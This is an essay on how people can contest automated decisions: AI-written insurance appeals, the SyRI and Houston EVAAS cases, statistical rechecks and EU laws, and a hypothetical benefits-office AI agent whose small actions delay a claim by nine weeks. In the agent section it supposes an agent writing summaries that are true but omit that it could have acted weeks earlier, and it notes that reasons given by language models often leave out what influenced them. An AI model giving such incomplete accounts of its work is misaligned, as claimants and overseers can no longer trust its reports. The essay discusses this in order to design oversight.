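If patients appealed 10% of those 73 million denials, insurers would need about 1,200 full-time reviewers to answer the 7.3 million appeals at 20 minutes each. Large insurers could together afford that. The quality of the appeals may be a bigger problem. When an appeal letter takes a minute to write, more people will appeal denials that were correct, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the insurer's system will wrongly overturn some of them. Everyone who pays premiums then shares the cost of treatments that don't help.

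Insurers could use AI to answer AI-written letters, but then a patient whose claim was denied by one program might hear only from another. A filing fee would reduce the number of appeals but also deter poor patients with good cases. It would be better if the AI advocate told people when they had no case, though a company that earns $50 per appeal has little reason to make it do that.

### Loyalty and liability

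A lawyer who breaks her duty of loyalty to a client can lose her licence. Whose interests an AI tool serves depends on the company behind it and on who pays that company. Claimable has reportedly signed contracts with four drug manufacturers to challenge insurance denials on patients' behalf. A manufacturer and a patient both want the insurer to pay for the prescribed drug, but only the patient benefits from learning that a cheaper one would work as well. The service should at least tell patients who is paying for their appeal letters.

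Bad advice can also make a patient miss her chance to appeal. If the tool lists the deadline as a year when she has only 180 days from the day she received the denial, she could file too late and have to pay for the treatment herself. GetMyYes labels its template "not legal or medical advice" and leaves users to send their own letters. Such disclaimers leave much of the risk with users, who turn to the tool because they cannot judge the advice themselves.

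Courts and regulators have begun to hold companies responsible for AI advice in related cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission said the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Neither case settles what an advocate owes a patient whose appeal it ruins, because the first concerned a company's advice to its own customers and the second concerned advertising.

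Lawmakers could make these services liable for errors they can reasonably check for, such as a wrong deadline, a misquoted policy or an invented study, but not for appeals that fail on their merits. Liability for every error might force a nonprofit that provides free appeal letters to close, and many of its users would then not appeal.

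## Group challenges by welfare claimants, teachers and platform workers

An AI advocate helps a patient contest a single denial, but people can also join together to challenge the system behind thousands of decisions. They may then not have to show what went wrong in any one case. Groups in the Netherlands and Texas ended the use of two systems this way, although neither the groups nor the judges learned exactly how the systems reached their results.

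### The Dutch welfare fraud system

From 2014, Dutch law let public authorities combine their records to look for people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. The system, called SyRI, could use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records. It gave points for warning signs, with more points for rarer ones. Government analysts then checked the people who reached a threshold and could issue a "risk report", which marked someone as worth investigating, though no one had to tell that person.

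Several civil society groups sued the State, and the trade union FNV joined them. In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in their favour under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life to protect the country's economy, but only if this is necessary and strikes a fair balance. The court accepted that welfare fraud was costly enough to justify some such system. It also found that a risk report significantly affected a person even if no investigation followed, because the authorities could keep it for up to two years.

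The court found that SyRI did not strike the required balance. The State said it was a simple decision tree but would not disclose the model or its warning signs, because people might then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check this description or whether the signs indicated fraud. It also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a report. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they considered problem districts, and the court could not tell whether they had done enough to stop it from linking fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. No independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed so much data.

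Two writers sued alongside the groups, but the court rejected their claims because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. Few people could have shown this, because SyRI worked in secret. The groups did not have to, because Dutch law lets associations sue for the interests they represent. When the court declared the SyRI legislation non-binding, it also protected people who never knew that the authorities had a report on them.

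If the State described SyRI correctly, the system was secret, but people could have understood it if they had been shown how it worked. The judgment still matters for models that people cannot understand, because the court objected that no "further legal safeguards" compensated for the lack of insight into the model. A government that cannot explain its model might therefore comply if, for example, an independent body tested the model's accuracy and its effects on different neighbourhoods before each project. The court did not specify which safeguards would be enough.

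### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with a program called EVAAS, which compared their students' progress on standardized tests with the state average. The program divided this difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. If the standard error was 2 points, a teacher whose students fell 4.02 points short would score −2.01 and get the lowest rating, while a shortfall of 3.98 points would give a score of −1.99 and the next rating up. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

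The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and nine teachers sued the district. SAS, which made EVAAS, kept the calculation secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The union's expert had far more access than a teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a single wrong score, because that would require paying to reanalyze the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. A teacher could therefore verify her own score only with the data behind all the others, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

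In that opinion, Judge Stephen Smith held that the teachers could go to trial on their claim under the US Constitution, which entitles them to a fair procedure before they lose their jobs. He compared them to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. If a public employer bases dismissals on secret scores that nobody can check, he wrote, the remedy is to end the policy without making the company reveal its secrets.

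The district settled before trial in October 2017, agreeing to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

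The judge considered a score accurate if the program had calculated it correctly from the right data, whether or not it measured good teaching. An opaque model could meet that standard if the district gave the teachers' experts the data and let them rerun the model, because experts can reproduce a result without understanding it.

### Rechecking 400 refusals

Both groups succeeded because people could not check the system. A group that gets access to an agency's files can also show that the system makes too many mistakes.

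Suppose a benefits agency uses an opaque model to refuse 20,000 claims a year and has promised that no more than 5% of the refusals will be wrong. A single refused claimant cannot show where the model went wrong. Even if she proved that her refusal was a mistake, the agency could reply that it was one of the 1,000 mistakes it had expected.

Now suppose a court orders a recheck of 400 refusals picked at random, and experienced caseworkers compare each one with the claimant's documents. If the agency has kept its promise, they should find about 20 wrong refusals, and hardly ever more than 35. Instead they find 100, or 25%. Allowing for chance in the choice of files, the true rate is very probably between 21% and 29%, which means the model has wrongly refused around 5,000 people. The system fails by the agency's own standard, and the caseworkers could establish this without an explanation of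 any refusal.

A smaller recheck would prove much less. Three wrong refusals in 20 files is 15%, but a system that is wrong 5% of the time would produce at least three in about one of every 13 checks of that size. The files must also be chosen at random, because people who ask a claimants' association for help are more likely than others to have a good case.

The result also helps the claimant who could not prove anything on her own. There is about a one-in-four chance that the agency wrongly refused her claim, which gives a court a good reason to make the agency recheck it along with all the others.

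### Laws that let groups act

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people ask a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain to an authority or go to court for them. The Dutch fines came after a human rights association complained on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Member states may also let such organisations act without anyone's request, which is useful when people do not know that a system has affected them. In a German consumer association's case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that an association acting this way does not have to identify a particular victim.

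However, states can decline to offer this second option. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, which draws on experts in ten member states, reports that authorities and courts widely underenforce data rights at work. It recommends that all states implement Article 80 in full.

The Representative Actions Directive, adopted in 2020 and in effect since June 2023, lets approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of groups of consumers. They can ask a court to stop a practice, without having to prove that any consumer lost money, or to order compensation. The directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. An association could use it for people refused loans or for phone customers like CK. It would not have helped the teachers or the Dutch benefit claimants, because it applies only to consumers' dealings with businesses.

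The Platform Work Directive of 2024 entitles platform workers to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Workers are also entitled to an explanation of decisions that software makes or supports, so a platform cannot avoid giving one by having a person approve the result. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the suspension or closure takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

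The directive also gives rights to workers' representatives. Platforms must evaluate their systems' effects on workers at least every two years and involve the representatives in the evaluation. The representatives can bring in an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay reasonable costs. The expert could find out whether the software flags drivers who work at night more often than others, without knowing why it flagged any of them. But the right to an expert covers only workers with employee status, and platforms treat most of their workers as self-employed. The directive therefore makes it easier for people who are freelancers only on paper to claim employee status.

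Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive. Unions warn that some other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. In the 23 late countries, platform workers generally cannot enforce the new rights against a private company until national law contains them.

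### Limits on access requests

In the meantime, workers rely mainly on the GDPR's right to see their own data. Uber and Ola drivers used it to ask how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and handled ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose much of this information. A union that collects such data from several hundred drivers can compare what they earned for similar trips, which a single driver cannot do.

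The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would let companies refuse a person's request for their personal data, or charge for it, if the person is using the right of access for purposes other than data protection. At present the purpose does not matter. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a dental patient was entitled to a free copy of the records even if the patient wanted them to prepare a claim against the dentist.

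In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims. They concluded that the proposal would have given Uber and Ola broader grounds for refusing the drivers' requests (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Workers might have to make more specific requests, challenge refusals or find a lawyer to get information that their employer already holds.

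This was a thought experiment by an institute with ties to unions, and a court might have ordered the companies to disclose the data anyway. But the change seems especially dangerous for group challenges, because a company that receives 300 similar requests from union members can easily guess that they are preparing for a dispute.

BDA (2026), the German employers' confederation, supports the limit and also wants employers to be able to refuse requests that would take disproportionate effort. The privacy organisation noyb sees the companies as the problem, and its *Digital Omnibus reality check* reports that 83.5% of access requests did not get a proper answer. A post on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) objects that a company cannot know why someone really wants their data. If people can get around the limit by naming a different purpose, it would mostly stop those who are honest about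 wanting evidence or who have had no legal advice.

### Where group challenges fall short

A low overall error rate can hide a group that the system treats badly. Suppose that 400 of the agency's 20,000 refusals concern people with irregular working hours, and that the model is wrong in half of those cases but in only 3% of the rest. Its overall error rate is then 3.9%, so the agency has kept its promise. A random recheck of 400 files would include about eight from this group, too few for anyone to notice the pattern. An association could ask for a recheck of that group alone, but it would first have to suspect the problem.

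Somebody also has to pay for the challenge. The SyRI case took almost two years. The Houston case took about three, and the union involved had more than 6,000 members. The Dutch council that represents benefit recipients in national policy tried to join the SyRI case, but the court refused because the council is not a legal entity that can sue. People who apply for the same job usually do not know one another and have no union to sue for them.

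Even after a successful challenge, the people affected may get no explanation. The Dutch court did not order the State to reveal SyRI's warning signs. Houston teachers who resigned or retired under pressure over their scores may never have learned whether the scores were correct. Their union had asked the court to stop the policy, which would protect other teachers but would not explain the low scores of those who had left.

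A system that is right on average is much harder to challenge. The Houston teachers also argued that EVAAS was too unreliable to judge them rationally. One criticism, Education Week (2017) reports, was that it put teachers of high-achieving students and of students still learning English at risk of lower scores. But one of the teachers' own experts agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Judge Smith rejected the argument because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". If the district had let teachers check the calculation, it could probably have kept dismissing them over scores that misjudged some of them.

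A recheck also depends on people who can recognise a wrong decision. In the benefits example, caseworkers could compare each refusal with the claimant's documents. But if the decisions require difficult judgements that the system makes better than people do, a recheck has the same weakness as individual human review. Reviewers who are wrong in 15% of cases would report about 60 errors in 400 files even if the system had made none, so the agency could fairly attribute most of the reported errors to the reviewers.

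## AI agents whose effects build up over many small actions

People who appeal against a denial or ask for a recheck can point to a decision that one organisation made on a particular day and that noticeably affected someone's life. An AI agent, a system that pursues a task by taking many actions over time, can do as much harm without making any such decision.

### Nine weeks, a few days at a time

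Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to prepare claims for payment. A woman too ill to work applies at the start of January. The agent chooses which document to request next, which claim to work on first and when to send a reminder. It takes about 400 such actions on her claim in six months. A caseworker approves the claim at the end of June. The office then pays her in full, but nine weeks later than it pays most people with similar claims.

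| Action | Times | Delay each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting a document that an earlier letter could have included | 4 | 6 days | 24 days |
| Working on other people's claims first | 30 | half a day | 15 days |
| Reminding her former employer late | 3 | 5 days | 15 days |
| Requesting a bank statement again because the first had gone out of date | 1 | 9 days | 9 days |

The other 362 actions made no difference. Meanwhile, she borrowed money to pay her rent.

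Anyone who checked these actions one at a time would probably approve them all, since human caseworkers do the same things. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, describes a related problem called compounding errors, in which an agent gets incomplete data from a badly written query, treats it as complete and acts on wrong conclusions. Such errors are more likely in longer tasks. If an agent gets 99.9% of its actions right and its mistakes are independent, a series of 400 actions will contain at least one mistake about a third of the time. But the woman's claim could run nine weeks late even if nobody would call any of the agent's actions a mistake.

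### Looking for the decision

To use Article 22 of the GDPR, the claimant has to identify a decision that affected her seriously enough. Under the usual test, which the AEPD repeats, a decision is serious enough if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact on them, or exclude or discriminate against them. The longest delay from any one action was nine days, which probably isn't enough.

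The approval in June was significant, but it went in her favour and a person made it. An explanation of it would cover why she qualified but not why she waited.

The office's instructions to the agent may be the real cause. If the office told it to finish as many claims as possible each week, simple claims would tend to go first, and hers was complicated. But those instructions came from people and applied to all claimants, so they are not an automated decision about her.

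A court could also treat the 400 actions together as one decision to make her wait. The EU court has already read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score. Treating the actions as one decision seems to fit the purpose of Article 22 best, because otherwise an office could avoid the rule by splitting a decision into small enough pieces. However, such a decision is hard to date. If the delay built up evenly, she had lost only about a week by day 20. The delay may have become significant when she could no longer pay her rent, and the agent's records would not show that date.

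If a court accepted this reading, the office would owe her an explanation and whatever safeguards are in the law that lets it automate. If not, she would still have her general right to see and correct her data.

Some national laws also let people contest delays. Dutch administrative law, for example, lets people appeal an authority's failure to decide on time as if it were a decision. But they can do this only after the authority misses its legal deadline, so if the deadline is generous, an agent could add nine weeks to a claim without giving the claimant this right to appeal.

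### What regulators have said

The Spanish guidance came out on 18 February 2026. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the AEPD was the first European data protection authority to publish such detailed guidance on agents. The guidance separates Article 22 decisions from "other automated actions", such as emailing somebody's personal data, which organisations must manage as risks. It has no rule for adding small actions together, so all 400 would probably fall into the less protected category.

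In January, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on its early thinking about AI agents. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* says organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. It also warns that people may have less opportunity to intervene meaningfully because agents take so many actions.

In October the ICO asked companies for evidence about AI agents by 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 separate requests. One is about how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages, which is close to the claimant's problem. The ICO will use the answers to develop guidance and a statutory code. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance as forthcoming.

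Neither the European Data Protection Board nor the Irish Data Protection Commission seems to have settled whether an agent's small actions can add up to a decision. The board does not appear to have issued an opinion on agents, and its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) deal with how companies collect training data. The Irish commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, is mainly about companies training models on private messages that agents can read. The commission is still assessing other issues with agents.

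### Which company has the evidence

The claimant deals with the benefits office, but the office did not build the agent. Suppose the office hired a software supplier, which runs the agent on another company's frontier model. Her former employer leaves questions about pay to a payroll company that uses its own agent.

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot describe automated decisions as chains of this kind and argue that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that applied.

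Suppose the developer updates the model in April and the agent then starts requesting documents one at a time. The office's records show four separate letters but not the update. Unless the supplier noted which version was running, nobody may be able to connect the letters to the update.

The office still owes the claimant an answer, because in the AEPD's analysis a company that handles personal data for the office as part of the claim is normally a processor, which works on the office's behalf. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The AEPD wants organisations to document which company does what with the data, and to control when updates take effect. A large ministry could put these requirements in its contracts, but a small town's benefits office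 has little power over a frontier AI company.

Identifiers would help the claimant work out whom to ask for evidence, but would not provide the evidence itself. The ICO has asked for evidence on logs that record each agent's identity alongside its actions. If every message carried an identifier traceable to a responsible organisation, the claimant could find out that the payroll company's agent had left three questions about her earnings unanswered. The identifier would have to outlast the agent because, as the ICO notes, organisations may create agents for a single task and then shut them down.

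### What a log can show

The ICO expects that agents may have to document their decisions in records that are readable, verifiable and accurate. The AEPD recommends recording the inputs, the intermediate steps and the settings that control random choices, so that somebody can reproduce a decision later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data to the effect of each action, with an entry for every handoff between agents. It would list the model's output, the agent's decision and the action separately. For this claim, the record might show that the model's output listed two payslips to request but the agent's letter listed only one.

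A complete log could still be useless to the claimant. Fewer than one in ten entries affected the delay, and an entry such as "12 March: requested January payslip" doesn't show that the agent could have asked in February.

Totalling the days spent waiting for each party would make the log shorter but misleading. The claimant would appear to have caused 33 days of delay, more than half of the total, because the office was formally waiting for her during the 24 days of extra document requests and the nine days for the second bank statement. Her employer would account for 15 days and the office for only the remaining 15. To see what actually caused the delay, somebody has to compare the order in which the agent worked with a better one, such as requesting every document in the first week.

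Her log also leaves out the claims that went ahead of hers. The records of those claims contain other people's personal data, so a data protection authority might have to examine them for her.

The log may no longer exist by the time she asks for it. If the agent counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the office will have to keep its logs for at least six months once that duty applies. An office that kept them for only six months would delete January's entries in July, just after paying her.

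The biggest gap is that a log shows what the agent did but not why. The agent could write down a reason each time it put her claim back, but the reasons language models give often leave out what influenced them. Rerunning the six months would not settle the matter either. The AEPD warns that a different word or a short delay can lead an agent to act differently. If that happened in the rerun, the claimant and her employer would have to answer letters they never received.

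The office could instead rerun each of the 30 postponements from stored inputs, after removing from the file any mention that she needs an interpreter. If her claim then moved ahead in 25 of them, that would be strong evidence of discrimination through repeated half-day delays, though someone would have to think of testing for it.

### Summaries and stopping points

The ICO has also asked about summaries that an agent produces after finishing a task. This claimant would get hers in July, too late to save her any time. A monthly summary would be more useful, but it would compress about 67 actions into a few lines. The agent might write, "We have asked for your January payslip and are waiting for your reply," which would be true but would leave out that it could have asked weeks earlier.

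Somebody therefore has to check the summaries. The ICO suggests organisations may need a separate system or agent to read the logs, but then they would have to check its work too. An ordinary program could calculate the figures, such as how long the claim has taken and how long similar claims usually take. Staff could compare a sample of the summaries with the logs. The claimant would then get reliable facts, but still no reasons.

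Thresholds can stop an agent before the harm grows. The AEPD recommends human approval for high-impact or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice the median length. It also recommends automatic cut-offs for problems such as endless loops. These measures would have helped little here. The AEPD counts sending a message as irreversible, so a caseworker might have had to approve every letter, but each one looked reasonable. Approving all 400 actions would probably have changed nothing and, at a minute each, would have taken nearly seven hours.

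A limit on the total delay would work better. Suppose the agent must stop and notify both the claimant and a caseworker when a claim falls more than 14 days behind similar ones. If the delay built up evenly, the agent would stop in the sixth week, early enough to avoid up to 49 of the 63 days of delay.

The office has to choose carefully what the limit measures. If it counted only the days the claim spent waiting for the office, the total would not pass 14 until the 29th of the 30 postponements. If the agent slowed down every claim, hers would not fall behind similar ones, so the office would also need a fixed target.

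Lawmakers could use the same limit to set the date of the decision. Once a claim passed the limit, the office would owe the claimant an explanation and a human review, as if it had made an automated decision that day. Any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, because a person with savings can manage for 14 days more easily than a person with none.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its actions

*AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) summarises advice that the AEPD published in October for people who use agents. The AEPD advises users to learn how to stop an agent before they need to, and expects providers to offer an activity history and a way to stop the agent immediately. The benefit claimant is not the agent's user, so she has none of these controls.

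Article 21 of the GDPR gives her something similar. She can object at any time, on grounds relating to her own situation, to an authority's use of her data for a public task, and she doesn't have to identify a decision first. But if her objection succeeds, the office must stop using the data, and she wants the office to keep working on her claim. A standing right to have a caseworker take over would suit her better, and the AEPD mentions letting people request human action as an extra safeguard. She would still need to know that her claim was running late, and the caseworker might have a longer queue than the agent.

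The AEPD also recommends making some of an agent's actions reversible. The office can move a claim back up the queue, withdraw an unnecessary request or correct a wrong entry in the file, but it cannot unsend a letter, undo the disclosure of her personal data to another organisation or recover the nine weeks she lost.

Undoing even the reversible actions helps only for a while. If the office restores her place in the queue on the same day, she loses at most a few hours. By July, restoring it would not help her. The office could repay the interest on her loan, but it could not get her flat back if her landlord had evicted her.

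An interim payment in the sixth week could prevent that, even if nobody yet knew what was causing the delay. The office would deduct it from the benefit it later owed her. If her claim failed, the office would have to recover money she had probably spent on rent, so it would have to accept some losses.
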